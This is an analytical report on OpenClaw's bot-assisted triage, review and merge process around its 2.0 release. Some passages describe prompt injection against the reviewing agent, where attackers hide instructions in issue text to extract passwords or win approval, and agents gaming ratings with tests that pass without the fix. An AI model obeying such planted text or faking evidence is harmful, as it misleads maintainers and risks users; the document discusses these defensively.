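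Even an honest record doesn't guarantee that an account is safe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites the hidden backdoor in the compression software xz and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through shared software packages. In both cases the malicious releases came from already-trusted developer accounts, so limits on newcomers would not have stopped them. Chiang argues that projects also need more reviewers and tighter control over what each trusted account may do.

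## Sorting and reviewing pull requests with bots

Between the July release and 2.0, OpenClaw's item numbers rose by about 26,000, so people and their agents opened roughly 550 issues and pull requests a day. The maintainers couldn't read them all closely, so OpenClaw uses two bots to sort them. Barnacle uses fixed rules to check how a pull request is presented. ClawSweeper uses an AI model to read each item and compare it with the code.

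Keeping the two bots separate means that simple cases never depend on a model's judgement. A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and can't be overridden by a clever description, but it can't determine whether a fix works. A model can investigate that, though it is slower, costs money, and is sometimes wrong. According to OpenClaw, neither bot replaces a maintainer's judgement.

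### Barnacle's fixed rules

Barnacle may add a label, post a comment or close a pull request in any of these cases:

- The description is mostly empty or doesn't explain the problem.
- The contributor has attached no useful evidence.
- The change consists only of documentation, tests, refactoring, CI or infrastructure work, and the contributor hasn't linked to any sign that a maintainer wanted it.
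- The feature seems to belong in a plugin or on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of add-ons.
- The branch contains unrelated work.
- The author has more than 20 open pull requests.

The last rule shows how Barnacle works. A small program searches GitHub for the author's open pull requests and adds the label "r: too-many-prs" if there are too many. Labels that begin with "r:" trigger prepared responses, and this one closes the pull request with instructions to reduce the number of open pull requests and then reopen or resubmit. Maintainers are exempt. If GitHub rejects the search, the program treats the count as zero, so a pull request may get through even if its author is over the limit.

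Koc originally set the limit at ten in *CI*, the commit that added the rule. By early May the project had doubled it because contributors were sending good work, according to *ClawSweeper Goes Full Loop, Vibe-Kanban Shuts Down Onstage & the AI-Slop Reckoning* (2026), a news digest. Fixes for Windows were especially welcome, since almost all the maintainers used MacBooks.

Barnacle runs only OpenClaw's own trusted code and never downloads or runs a contributor's code. To label and close pull requests, it needs a GitHub token, a kind of password that gives a program permission to make changes. If Barnacle ran code from a stranger's pull request, that code might be able to steal or use the token.

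Another program, separate from both bots, can mark an unassigned issue or pull request as stale after 14 days without activity and close it after 7 more. It marks a pull request assigned to a maintainer as stale 27 days after it was opened, regardless of later updates, and closes it after 7 more days without activity. This keeps abandoned work from piling up, but the program may also close items whose contributors are still waiting for a maintainer to reply.

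### How ClawSweeper reviews an item

OpenClaw has changed ClawSweeper often. The fullest description of the bot is its README, OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, in a version from after mid-October 2026, at least six weeks after the release of 2.0. The basic sequence was already in place in April. A model reviews an item and writes a report, and a separate program acts on the report later.

**Scheduling.** ClawSweeper checks new and recently active items every hour and runs an extra intake for the newest every five minutes. It checks other items less than 30 days old daily and older, inactive issues weekly. GitHub can also notify it about a single item, which then goes straight into the queue. A check doesn't always lead to a new review. Under the autumn rules, each pull request got one automatic review, and someone had to request any more.

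At that time, OpenClaw scheduled reviews up to a target of 220 an hour, or about 5,300 a day. That is nearly ten times the number of items that arrived each day before 2.0, so the queue should normally clear, although repeat reviews use some of the capacity.

If a pull request changes more than 50,000 lines, ClawSweeper proposes closing it without review, unless a maintainer has labelled it an accepted exception. Codex could hardly examine that much code in the ten minutes it has for each item. A scanner also searches the changes for passwords and access keys. If it finds one that works, the review doesn't start.

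To review an item, ClawSweeper gives Codex a copy of the code, the item's text and information about related items. Codex can also look at attached screenshots, and it gets videos as sheets of still frames. It has no credentials for changing anything on GitHub. In the standard setup, a filter on its internet connection allows only read requests to a short list of sites, including GitHub and OpenClaw's documentation. If Codex leaves any change in the copy of the code, the review fails.

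**Report and comment.** The review produces a text file for each item with the decision, the evidence for it, any faults Codex found, and a fingerprint of the item's state on GitHub at the time. ClawSweeper then posts one public comment and edits it after later reviews, so old results don't fill up the discussion. The comment's "Rank-up moves" and "Proof guidance" sections list what the contributor should improve and what evidence to add. When a question needs a maintainer's ruling, Codex can write it out separately with the options, a recommendation and the likely owner's name.

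A contributor who has made the changes can comment "@clawsweeper re-review" to get a new review. OpenClaw asks people not to request one before the code, description and evidence are up to date, or while someone else is working on the pull request. Reviews can take hours to arrive. Anyone still waiting several hours after updating a pull request can ask in the project's online chat.

Codex can only propose closing an item. A separate program with fixed rules runs every 15 minutes and looks for proposals marked high-confidence. It fetches each item from GitHub again and compares it with the fingerprint. If anything except the bot's own comment has changed, the program leaves the item alone. It also checks the labels, author and any linked items before closing anything, and closes at most 40 items in a batch. For reviews of single items, OpenClaw creates the credentials for these changes only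 after Codex has stopped running.

OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) shows an example of this check from 1 May. Of the 15 most recent reviews it lists, 14 left the item open. In the other, Codex proposed closing a pull request that added a time limit setting for image generation, and the second program rejected the proposal as invalid.

### What ClawSweeper may close

The list of permitted reasons has doubled since April. *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things*, a post on Remote OpenClaw, a blog about the project, gives the original five. A slightly later list has seven, and the autumn README has ten.

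| Version | ClawSweeper may propose closing an item if |
|---|---|
| First list, April 2026 | the main line already contains the change; the bug no longer occurs there; the idea belongs on ClawHub; the item makes too little sense to act on; or an issue is more than 60 days old and lacks the details needed to check it |
| Added later in April | it duplicates another item, or another has replaced it; or it is clear but can't be dealt with in this repository |
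| Added by autumn 2026 | a pull request is mostly unrelated or unmergeable changes; a low-rated outside pull request never received the requested evidence and has been idle for 14 days; or an outside pull request has been abandoned for 30 days as a draft, while waiting for its author or with failing checks |

Some of the autumn additions may date from after 2.0. Everything not on the list stays open. An issue also stays open while a pull request meant to fix it is open. At first the bot could not close items opened by maintainers, but now it can if it has verified that the main branch already contains the change.

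Remote OpenClaw praised the original list because outsiders could check the reasons and the bot wasn't making product decisions. Most of those reasons are matters of fact. If ClawSweeper claims a feature already exists, for example, the person who requested it can check. The newer reasons are harder to check, because a "low-rated" pull request is one that ClawSweeper itself rated low. A bad review can later lead to a closure, although the contributor has two weeks to respond.

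OpenClaw has also built two stricter policies that are off by default. One would gradually close the oldest and weakest pull requests of people who have too many open. The other would let the bot propose closing some pull requests for well-made features that no maintainer has said the project wants. This second policy would bring the bot much closer to deciding what belongs in the product, so a project that copies ClawSweeper should think carefully before turning it on.

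### Finding duplicates with gitcrawl

When several people fix the same bug, maintainers may review the same work repeatedly unless someone notices the duplicates. OpenClaw's *gitcrawl* program copies issues and pull requests into a database on a maintainer's computer and groups the ones that seem related.

It represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. By default, it links two items if their similarity is at least 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Linking an issue to a pull request requires a score of at least 0.93. For a weak match, the titles must also share words, which keeps vague similarities from joining unrelated items. Direct references also count as evidence, such as a pull request mentioning an issue by number. The linked items form a cluster of up to 40.

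A cluster is only a list of candidates, because pull requests with similar descriptions can propose different changes. OpenClaw warns maintainers' agents that gitcrawl is "not the final source of truth" and instructs them to check GitHub before acting.

The first week's results show that some decisions still needed human judgement. OpenClaw's *Clownfish* (2026) describes an early tool that gave Codex one cluster at a time to sort out. By 30 April, it had processed 360 clusters and completed 30 closures, 22 of them as duplicates. Another 51 clusters needed a person. In one, two pull requests used different settings to change how OpenClaw handles mentions in group conversations on Feishu, a workplace messaging app, so a maintainer had to choose the design. In another, someone had to decide which layout the project wanted for its scheduled-task editor.

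ClawSweeper now uses clusters as background for its reviews, but it doesn't close anything on the basis of a cluster alone. Before it closes one pull request in favour of another, it checks that the other can realistically be merged. The one kept open must have convincing evidence and no serious conflicts with the current code, and it can't be up for closure itself. Without this rule, the project could close a good fix as a duplicate of one that it later rejects.

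The published conditions don't include which pull request came first, so the bot could close the original and leave open a copy with better screenshots.

### Repair and automatic merging

Around the time of 2.0, ClawSweeper could also change code. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper*, a set of instructions for agents that operate the bot, describes two modes. In "autofix", the bot reviewed a pull request, had Codex fix the faults and reviewed the result, repeating these steps within set limits. "Automerge" did the same and then merged the pull request. The bot ignored commands to start either mode unless a maintainer posted them.

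Before an automatic merge, all of these conditions had to hold:

- ClawSweeper had approved the exact latest version of the code.
- The automatic checks had passed, and GitHub reported no obstacle to merging.
- The pull request was not a draft.
- Nobody had added the label that calls for human review.
- Two project-wide switches for merging, both off by default, were on.

The bot could make at most ten repairs to a pull request and only one per version, which prevented endless repair loops. Posting "@clawsweeper stop" added the human-review label, which blocked the merge. If ClawSweeper couldn't safely edit the contributor's branch, it could open a replacement pull request, name the original author as co-author, and then close the original. OpenClaw kept unapproved security work, such as reports of leaked passwords, out of the repair system.

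As with reviews, Codex never held the credentials to make these changes on GitHub. It wrote the repair, and ordinary programs with temporary tokens uploaded the code and merged it.

The early results were modest. On 1 May, the dashboard listed 588 attempts to close or merge items during repair work. The bot completed 30 closures and 23 merges, 9% of the total, blocked 275 attempts and skipped 260. Yet the dashboard counted 337 of 371 clusters, or 91%, as successful, so a run must count as a success if it finishes properly, even if it closes or merges nothing. Completed actions are a better measure of how well a bot like this works.

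Repairs were even less successful at first. On 30 April, Clownfish listed 164 attempted repairs and none carried out. Sometimes the tests failed or the main branch had changed, and sometimes Codex made no changes after three tries. These figures come from the tool's first days and may understate what it could do by August. A high share of blocked actions can also mean that the safeguards work.

OpenClaw had retired repair, autofix and automerge by the time of the autumn README, which gives no reason. ClawSweeper went back to reviewing items and closing some of them. A team that copies the whole process behind 2.0 would be adopting its most automated part, which the project dropped within a few months.

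### The April clean-up

ClawSweeper began with a huge backlog. OpenClaw created the bot's repository late on 23 April 2026, according to OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper* (2026). Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reports that up to 50 copies of Codex worked in parallel and closed about 4,000 issues in one day. GitHub's and OpenAI's request limits held the bot back more than the model did.

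Figures from the bot's own status page support this. Remote OpenClaw's *What Is ClawSweeper?* (2026) copied them on the morning of 25 April, about 36 hours after the repository was created. By then the bot had closed 3,907 items, and another 3,380 proposed closures were waiting. It had reviewed 13,416 of the 13,502 issues and pull requests that were still open.

If few new items arrived in those 36 hours, about 17,400 were open at the start, and ClawSweeper classified around 42% of them as closable. With 50 copies of Codex running, the average review can't have taken much more than eight minutes. No team of volunteers could have read the backlog that quickly. But thousands of people had their reports closed after a few minutes of machine reading, and nothing in these accounts indicates that a person checked the closures first.

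Machine Heart puts the backlog at only about 5,000 issues and just over 4,000 pull requests. Its figures probably come from later in the clean-up, since the pending closures would have cut the 8,420 issues still open on 25 April to roughly 5,000.

By 1 May, the main repository had 6,756 open items on record, half as many as six days earlier. ClawSweeper had reviewed 6,705 of them, or 99%, within the previous week, and only seven reviews had failed or were out of date. The dashboard also lists 15,569 closed items, but the bot didn't close them all. In a sample of 15 recent closures from ClawHub's repository, 11 were marked "closed externally after review", meaning someone other than the bot closed them.

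In May, The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month* reported that Steinberger's team ran about 100 copies of Codex in the cloud to review pull requests, find duplicates and write fixes, among other jobs. In the autumn, OpenClaw's settings allowed for 128. None of these coverage figures is from the seven weeks before 2.0, although the bot was in use throughout.

### Errors and safeguards

No published figure shows how often ClawSweeper wrongly closes an item or misses a fault. The dashboard counts a review as "failed" only if it didn't finish. A review that reached the wrong answer still counts as complete, so high coverage shows only that the bot looked at nearly everything.

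OpenClaw could estimate the error rate from records it already keeps. ClawSweeper logs when someone reopens an item it had filed as closed, which gives a minimum number of disputed closures. This count would be too low, since many people never return to an old report. Maintainers could get a better estimate by checking a few hundred randomly chosen closures without seeing the bot's reasoning. Any project that lets a model close reports should do this before the first big clean-up.

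Studies of other tools show why this gap matters, though they can't fill it. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) found that automated accounts had closed 73.8% of the accessibility reports it examined about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the study, even closing a report as "completed" doesn't establish that anyone fixed the problem. A shrinking backlog therefore may not mean there are fewer bugs.

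Missed faults may be common when one model reviews work that a similar model wrote. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) counted 51 times that a second model reviewed a change Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews (57%). The counts come from one person's logs, and the rate would be lower in ordinary work if he asked for a second review mainly on risky changes. OpenClaw runs the same risk because it asked contributors to run a Codex review before submitting and then used Codex again in ClawSweeper, so faults that Codex tends to overlook could pass both reviews. Some reviewers at OpenClaw also use other tools. Greptile's agents review pull requests there, and Val Alexander told GitHub that its AI assistant, Copilot, was useful for reviewing pull requests from AI.

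ClawSweeper guards against wrong closures mainly by allowing only a short list of reasons and requiring high confidence. But the model estimates its own confidence, so it can misread the code and still be confident. The final recheck only detects whether the item has changed since the review, so it would pass a mistaken proposal about an unchanged item. The author can object to the public comment, which includes the evidence, and a maintainer can reopen the item, but only if someone notices the mistake.

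Anyone can write an issue, so an attacker could also hide instructions in the text Codex reads, such as telling it to reveal a password or approve the code. OpenClaw assumes that attackers control this text, so it gives Codex no write credentials and restricts its internet access. The protection is weaker when OpenClaw's own agent does the review instead of Codex, because that setup lacks the filter and the sandbox and relies on an instruction to keep the agent from changing the code.

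Even in the stricter setup, misleading text can influence the verdict. A false approval does limited harm if a maintainer reads the code afterwards. It was more dangerous with automerge, where ClawSweeper's approval was one of the conditions for merging and a maintainer might not look again. Catching a bad change then depended on the other conditions, especially the tests and the requirement that a maintainer turn automerge on.

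Delays cause trouble because the project changes while items wait. A contributor may fix a fault after Codex has read the old version, or a maintainer may take over the pull request. The recheck handles these changes well, but a changed item must then wait again for a new review. Clownfish's list of blocked actions includes 18 that it stopped because the item had changed since the review. Maintainers and others with write access appear to wait less, because the autumn settings give their items a faster model service than the standard one outsiders get.

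Finally, contributors may work for the bot's approval instead of improving the software. "Rank-up moves" encourage this, particularly when a coding agent reads the comment, makes the listed changes and asks for another review. OpenClaw tells contributors that ratings are "not fixed merge targets", and its guide for maintainers treats copied bot output without the author's own fixes as a sign of a low-value pull request. ClawSweeper also has a separate label for evidence that comes only from simulated parts of the program, because an agent can produce such tests without running the real program.

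## How maintainers decide and merge

Whatever the bots leave open waits for a maintainer. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook*, the project's working agreement for maintainers, calls CI and ClawSweeper "backstops, not brains". According to OpenClaw's *Reports And Data*, a program builds the handbook and daily activity reports from the project's maintainer repository. That repository dates to 20 February 2026, when it contained an onboarding page and instructions for processing pull requests, according to *openclaw/maintainers*, its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of open-source software.

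The handbook has no date, but it covers ClawSweeper, which OpenClaw created in late April, and it was online by mid-June. The rules below were therefore in place before most of the work on 2.0, though the project may have changed some of them by August.

### The queue

OpenClaw's *PR Operations* sets out a daily routine:

1. The maintainer runs a program that builds or updates a queue of pull requests.
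2. A second program picks the next one and checks on GitHub that it is still open.
3. A third program writes a briefing for a coding agent, with any related pull requests, the reason for the item's place in the queue and the changes it depends on.
4. The maintainer pastes the briefing into an agent session and works with the agent until the pull request is ready to merge or close.
5. The maintainer records the decision, which can be to merge, close as a duplicate, close as not planned, or defer.

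The queue programs never merge or close anything on GitHub. The maintainer does that and then records it, so the queue is only as accurate as the maintainers' record-keeping.

Taking an item creates a claim, so that two people don't unknowingly work on the same one. Claims expire, which frees an item if its reviewer abandons it. Maintainers are supposed to check a claim that seems out of date before overriding it, since someone may still be working on the item. The example owner in the instructions is "codex-a", so a claim can apparently belong to one of several agent sessions a maintainer runs at once.

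When several pull requests fix the same problem, the maintainer can record one as merged and the rest as closed duplicates in a single step, but only if they are duplicates. If two changes overlap without being duplicates, for example by editing the same file for different reasons, the maintainer can make one wait for the other.

### Review, prepare, merge

The agent session uses three skills, which are sets of instructions an agent loads for a particular job. The agent uses the first to read the change and list its faults without editing anything. It uses the second to repair the important faults, run the tests and upload the repairs to the contributor's branch. It uses the third to do a squash merge, which combines the pull request's commits into one and adds that commit to the main line. The merge is tied to one exact version of the branch, so it can't include code added after the review.

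OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* asks maintainers to pause between these steps and consider whether the change is going in the right direction. An early version of the workflow, from Clawdis, was stricter and kept agents from writing anything to GitHub until the maintainer told them to go ahead.

The pauses are also a security measure. In March, the security company Snyk audited a maintainer skill with the same three steps. Snyk's *openclaw-maintainer* (2026) warns that the agent bases its verdicts, repairs and merges on text written by strangers. ClawSweeper doesn't give its model access to the credentials needed to change anything on GitHub, but an agent that uploads repairs and merges code needs them. Hidden instructions in a pull request could therefore do more harm through such an agent, unless the maintainer notices them in time. One of the changes OpenClaw lists for 2.0 lets maintainers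 review pull requests with restricted GitHub tokens, which should reduce the risk in the first step.

Fast merging can also make a test result out of date. At the average rate for 2.0, maintainers merged about 14 other changes in the hour after a pull request passed its tests. Two changes can each pass and still clash when combined, and the 2.0 record includes a code formatting fix after one such clash. By October, according to OpenClaw's *CI pipeline jobs*, the project's merge program accepted a test result up to 24 hours old if the pull request hadn't changed, but a separate check still had to confirm that the pull request fitted the current main branch.

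### Reports first, code second

OpenClaw tells maintainers to treat pull requests as "reports first and code second". If the contributor has found a real problem but written poor code, the maintainer writes a better fix in the same pull request. Josh Lehman told GitHub that OpenClaw was the first project where he had seen this become normal.

In a more traditional project, the reviewer lists the faults and waits for the contributor to fix them. That can take days, and a contributor who can't program would only pass the list to an agent. A maintainer with their own agent can often finish the work sooner.

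The original author still gets credit under rules in an early commit called *chore*, programmers' usual label for routine upkeep. Maintainers list the original author and themselves as co-authors of the merged code. They also post a comment that explains what they did and identifies the exact commits. If the contributor is new, they add the person's picture to the thanks list on the project's introductory page.

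This rewards people for useful reports, but it makes authorship hard to trace. For example, an entry in OpenClaw's *Release notes* about saving setup files completely includes thanks to @lockyer228 and @obviyus. The second account belongs to the maintainer Ayaan Zaidi, and the entry doesn't show who wrote the fix or whether Zaidi only reviewed it.

Rewriting also weakens review, because maintainers who rewrite a change can then merge it themselves. In its October instructions for GitHub's settings, OpenClaw recommends requiring zero general approvals to keep its existing policy for ordinary changes. So most merges probably didn't need a second person's approval, and a model may have been the only independent reviewer of the final code. A project with enough reviewers could require a second approval whenever a maintainer substantially rewrites a submission.

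### Evidence for a bug fix

OpenClaw forbids merging a bug fix solely because an issue, a pull request's description or an AI's explanation sounds right. Remote OpenClaw's *openclaw-pr-maintainer*, a copy of the project's skill for this work, lists what a maintainer needs first:

- evidence of the symptom, such as steps that reproduce it, logs or a failing test
- a verified cause, located by file and line
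- a fix that changes the code responsible
- a regression test where feasible, or else a manual check and a reason for having no test

OpenClaw has the same rule in its own instructions for coding agents.

A language model can write a convincing explanation of a bug that doesn't exist, as happened with issues from Ruiz's script at tldraw. The first two requirements force the explanation to match something a maintainer can check. The third catches patches that hide a symptom without fixing its cause.

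An agent can still produce all four items, including a test that passes whether or not the fix is present. The maintainer should therefore run the new test on the old code to check that it fails. The rule allows an exception when a test isn't feasible, which is reasonable for faults that appear only on a particular phone or with a paid account, but this is the easiest part of the rule to abuse.

The same skill limits what an agent may do on its own. If a maintainer asks for ten small bugs to fix, the agent may list only those for which it has evidence and a likely cause, even if there are fewer than ten. It must ask before closing or reopening more than five pull requests, and it may not close one just because tests fail. During this sorting, it may commit code only if "Peter" writes "commit" about that exact change. The use of Steinberger's first name suggests he wrote at least this part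 for his own sessions.

### Changes that need a conversation

Maintainers can handle most pull requests alone, but OpenClaw asks them to talk to the others before going ahead with any of these:

- changes to roughly 30 or more files, not counting documentation, or to 5,000 or more lines of code
- changes to the setup process for new users
- adding or removing a plugin, or moving one out of the main program
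- changes to the main list of outside software that OpenClaw depends on
- changes to the commands that users type in messaging apps
- new settings, or new ways for plugins to connect to the program
- security problems, which have a private channel
- anything the maintainer is unsure about

A new repository also needs an administrator's approval.

Small changes can need discussion as well as large ones. A new setting may take only ten lines, but once people rely on it, the project has to support it or break their installations. The handbook also warns that maintainers who work in parallel without telling each other produce duplicate fixes.

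The size limit is far below the 50,000 lines at which ClawSweeper proposes closing a pull request without review. If a change falls between the two limits, the bot can review it as usual, and the maintainer has to remember to raise it with the other maintainers.

### Automatic merging and the test bypass

ClawSweeper could still merge pull requests, but OpenClaw reserved this for trusted changes of limited scope. If a pull request was ambiguous, still changing or critical to a release, a maintainer was supposed to merge it through an agent session they could steer or with GitHub's merge button.

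GitHub can automatically merge a pull request once its tests pass. Under the early rules in *chore*, maintainers were to avoid this option and merge only after the tests had passed. The stated reason was to keep an accurate record of who had merged the change. Another benefit was that someone was present at the merge.

According to OpenClaw's October documentation, maintainers and administrators can also merge while tests are failing or unfinished. They do this by bypassing the "CI gate", a check that combines the results of all the required tests and normally must pass before GitHub allows a merge. The bypass also lets them skip the special approvals that outsiders otherwise need for changes to sensitive code or to dependencies, the outside software that OpenClaw uses. Without the bypass, an outsider's pull request needs these approvals even after a maintainer edits it, and each new commit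 requires a fresh one.

The bypass doesn't cover the files that define the security rules. OpenClaw plans to have its security team approve changes to those files under a separate rule with no exceptions. The documentation includes steps for turning that rule on and testing it, so it may not have been active yet.

The 2.0 change list includes the title "Document the audited maintainer CI gate bypass", so maintainers had some way to bypass the CI gate by August. The word "audited" suggests that the project records each use. No published figure shows how many of the 16,000 pull requests were merged this way.

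A bypass is useful when the main line is already broken, because every pull request may then fail the same test, including the one that would fix it. The handbook allows maintainers to ignore a failure that also occurs on the main line and is clearly unrelated to the change. By October, the gate did this automatically for some failures. The October documentation also allows maintainers to merge a change that itself causes an error, if a fix follows immediately. This is riskier because other people build on the broken code until the fix arrives. Anyone who copies the bypass should require a written reason for each use and review how often it was used every week.

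### An invented example

The following pull request and the people in it are invented, but the steps follow OpenClaw's published procedures.

Marta runs a café and has never programmed. Her OpenClaw agent sends some Telegram reminders twice after her laptop wakes from sleep. On 3 August 2026, she asks a coding agent to fix this and opens her first pull request, with a description of the problem and a screenshot of two identical messages. Barnacle flags no problems. A few hours later, ClawSweeper comments that the screenshot doesn't show the fix, asks for logs from before and after the change, and marks the pull request as waiting on its author.

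On 4 August, Marta adds the logs with her customers' names removed and posts "@clawsweeper re-review". This time the bot's result is positive, which counts as supporting evidence but not as approval.

A maintainer, Jonas, claims the pull request on 6 August. His briefing includes a second pull request for the same fault. The agent's review shows that Marta's code hides the second message after OpenClaw has created it. Jonas traces the cause to another file, where the program puts reminders it treats as unsent back in the queue without checking whether they have gone out. He has the agent replace Marta's code with a fix there and write a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new.

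Jonas reads the new code and uploads it to Marta's branch. After the automatic checks pass, he merges it with Marta as co-author, posts a comment explaining the change, closes the duplicate and records his decision. Users get the fix on 30 August. Marta counts as one of the first-time contributors, although none of her agent's code remains. Jonas needed her description and logs to find the fault.

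### How much time each change could get

Jonas could easily have spent an hour on this one fix. Maintainers had that long for each change only if enough of them were working.

On 11 May, OpenClaw listed 45 people with maintainer access and counted 28 as active. At least eight of the 28 only wrote in the project's chat, so no more than 20 had recorded activity on GitHub. On 25 May, OpenClaw counted 32 active maintainers, again including several who only chatted. Both counts predate the work on 2.0, and the team may have changed by then.

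Few maintainers could give the project all their time. Apart from the Foundation's six engineers, many maintainers work for companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian. On 11 May, Sally O'Malley of Red Hat told the others that she was busy with another project and would return to OpenClaw afterwards.

The average review time per pull request is the number of maintainers multiplied by the minutes each spends reviewing per day, divided by 327, the average number of pull requests merged per day. The table is based on everyone reviewing seven days a week and only one person reading each change.

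| Maintainers reviewing | Minutes per change at 2 hours a day | Minutes per change at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the Foundation's engineers) | 2 | 9 |
| 20 (the most with GitHub activity on 11 May) | 7 | 29 |
| 32 (everyone active on 25 May) | 12 | 47 |
| 45 (everyone with access) | 17 | 66 |

Twenty people reviewing for two hours a day is a reasonable guess, because maintainers also write code, direct agents and answer messages. That allows seven minutes per change. If they spent only one minute on each routine maintenance change, about a third of the total, they would have nearly 11 minutes for each of the others. But the table leaves out pull requests that maintainers read and rejected, as well as direct commits. Counting the direct commits would reduce these times by up to a tenth.

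Seven minutes is enough to check a reformatted test file, but not to understand a change to how messages survive a restart, let alone one that moves every conversation into a new database. Maintainers could spend an hour on such a change only by skimming many others.

Maintainers also shared the work unevenly, which an average does not show. Of the 146 pull requests merged across the project's repositories on 11 May, OpenClaw credits Steinberger with 70. He also had 387 of the day's 737 commits and Gideon Adegbesan had 302, together 93% of the total. If Steinberger had spent twelve hours only reading his own commits, he would have had less than two minutes for each.

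Written reviews were rare too. OpenClaw's report for 25 May lists 176 merges and only seven code review comments. The comment count may be incomplete, since the 11 May report lists no comments of any kind. Maintainers who correct the code directly also have less reason to comment on it. Codex writes the summaries in these reports, and they are less reliable than the counts. In its 25 May summary, Codex reports zero chat messages, but the table beside it lists 681.

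Models therefore probably read most of the code in 2.0 more closely than any person did. Maintainers could have looked at every description and the agent's findings, and studied the changes that worried them. OpenClaw's handbook allows this. In it, OpenClaw asks maintainers to understand the problem before accepting a fix but doesn't require them to read every line. If models did most of the close reading, the quality of the release depended heavily on how well they reviewed code and on whether maintainers picked the right changes to examine themselves.

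### Long hours

Maintainers also worked at weekends. On Saturday 23 May, OpenClaw counted 16 active maintainers and 87 merged pull requests. All 16 were probably active on GitHub, since the report includes no chat messages. That is not far below the maximum of 20, on the Monday two weeks earlier.

In their interview with GitHub, maintainers described relief and exhaustion. Lehman said agents did his work while he played with his three small children. Val Alexander had seen people become so absorbed that they thought of skipping a night's sleep to finish work that used to take a week. O'Malley said maintainers sometimes announced in the chat that they were going to "touch grass", meaning take a few hours off.

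These remarks come from a few people in a promotional video and predate the seven weeks of 2.0, but they point to a problem for anyone running a project like this. Agents can work through the night, and each task they finish gives the maintainer another decision to make. A tired maintainer can keep merging at the same rate by checking less, and the drop in checking wouldn't be visible in the number of merged pull requests.

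## Writing OpenClaw with OpenClaw

On 31 August 2026, the day after the release, Steinberger wrote on X, "Two months ago, we started the mission to 'build OpenClaw with OpenClaw'". According to Franzen, Steinberger described a gradual move from harnesses on each developer's own computer to team.openclaw.ai, a shared agent that is aware of what team members are working on. Steinberger called the new way of working a "game changer" and wrote that local harnesses now "feel like relics of the past".

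In a talk before 2.0, Koc attributed the project's speed to a process the team had engineered, not to luck or to agents looping indefinitely, according to AI Engineer. A shared agent could be one part of such a process. Steinberger did not claim that OpenClaw wrote the whole release, though his slogan can easily sound that way.

### Whose work the claim covers

Steinberger was writing about his own team, and outside contributors chose their own tools. In May, 45 people had maintainer access. If the team was about that size in August, it made up about 5% of the 933 contributors, though it may have written at least half of the changes.

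Some pull requests belong to both groups, because maintainers often finished newcomers' code themselves. A newcomer's tool may have written the first version of the code, and the team's shared agent may have written the final one.

The claim also covers only part of the period. Two months before the post, around the start of July, the team could not yet have shared its work in the way Steinberger describes. According to OpenClaw's release announcement, team members wanted to hand tasks to each other while building 2.0, but OpenClaw had no way to bring in a second person without losing the agent's context. To solve this, they built shared sessions, which are running conversations with the agent that several people can join or take over.

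The practice was under way by 12 August, when the notes for that day's episode of the project's podcast listed "using OpenClaw to build OpenClaw" and team servers among the topics (OpenClaw, 2026). The team hasn't said when everyone had switched, and probably about a quarter of the changes in 2.0 date from before mid-July, so the shared agent can't account for all the core team's work on the release either.

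### The harness and the model

OpenClaw was only the harness for the team's agent, and a model wrote the code. No public breakdown shows which models the team used for 2.0. Another team that copied the setup with a weaker model would probably get worse code.

Developers can also attach a separate coding harness to a session, as OpenClaw's *Session synchronization and attachment* explains. The Gateway, OpenClaw's server process, gives the harness temporary access to that session only and normally withdraws it when the harness closes. "Built with OpenClaw" could therefore describe a task in which OpenClaw kept the conversation and another harness edited the files.

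Much of the reviewing happened outside OpenClaw's harness too, because ClawSweeper normally ran Codex.

### How one agent serves a whole team

A team runs one Gateway on a machine that stays on, such as a rented server or an office Mac. According to OpenClaw, this is the same software a single user runs, with different settings. The project's documentation is undated, so some details below may be newer than 2.0.

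The Gateway stores each session's history and tracks work in progress. The browser app, the phone apps and the terminal all show the same copy, so a developer can start a task at a desk and check it from a phone without exporting anything. With a local harness, the conversation normally stays on the computer of the person who started it.

OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes three records that show who is involved in a session:

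- The creator is whoever started it, and this never changes.
- The owner is the person or agent responsible for it now. Team members can reassign a session much as they would assign an issue on GitHub.
- The participants are the people and agents who have sent it prompts.

Team members can also see who is watching and who is typing, but the model receives a message only after someone sends it. A message that begins by mentioning a colleague goes to that colleague. The agent doesn't reply to it, but reads it as background the next time it works. This lets people discuss a task inside the session without triggering the agent.

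Steinberger also credited "infinite compute with nodes and cloud sessions". Nodes are other devices connected to the Gateway. Several agents on one laptop compete for its processor and memory, and they stop when it sleeps. If the agents work on remote machines, a developer can run many tasks at once and leave them running overnight.

An agent can start new sessions for parts of a job. When it announces one in a team chat, it posts a link and the owner's name. If the person who asked for the work owns the original session, that person also owns the new one. Otherwise, the agent usually owns it. A team should regularly review the sessions that agents own, since there may be nobody checking them.

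The notes for a 2 September podcast episode mention "ending the 'meat proxy' workflow" (OpenClaw, 2026). A "meat proxy" is most likely a person who does little more than carry text between machines. For example, a developer copies an agent's findings into a chat, a colleague pastes them into a second agent, and the answer travels back the same way. Each copy takes time, and the person may leave out something the other agent needs.

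### A task passed between two developers

The following example is invented, but the features are in OpenClaw's documentation.

Nadia and Tom share a Gateway. On Monday afternoon, a user reports that when someone sends the agent several photos together on Telegram, some captions are missing. Nadia starts a session in the browser app and asks the agent to investigate. Working on a remote machine, the agent reproduces the fault with three photos and finds that the program keeps only the last caption. Its first fix joins all the captions, but a test of group conversations fails. Nadia has to leave, so she assigns the session to Tom.

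On Tuesday morning, Tom opens the same session. He can read the bug report, the commands the agent ran, the failed test and the edited code. He asks why the first fix broke group conversations, and the agent uses its earlier work to answer. Tom tells it to store each caption with its own photo. This time the tests pass, and the agent opens a pull request.

The commits name both developers if both have verified their GitHub accounts and left co-author credit on. The pull request also links to the session, so a reviewer with access can read the conversation that led to the code.

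With local harnesses, Nadia would have had to write a summary for Tom, and his agent would have started with only that. If she had forgotten to mention the failed fix, his agent might have tried it again.

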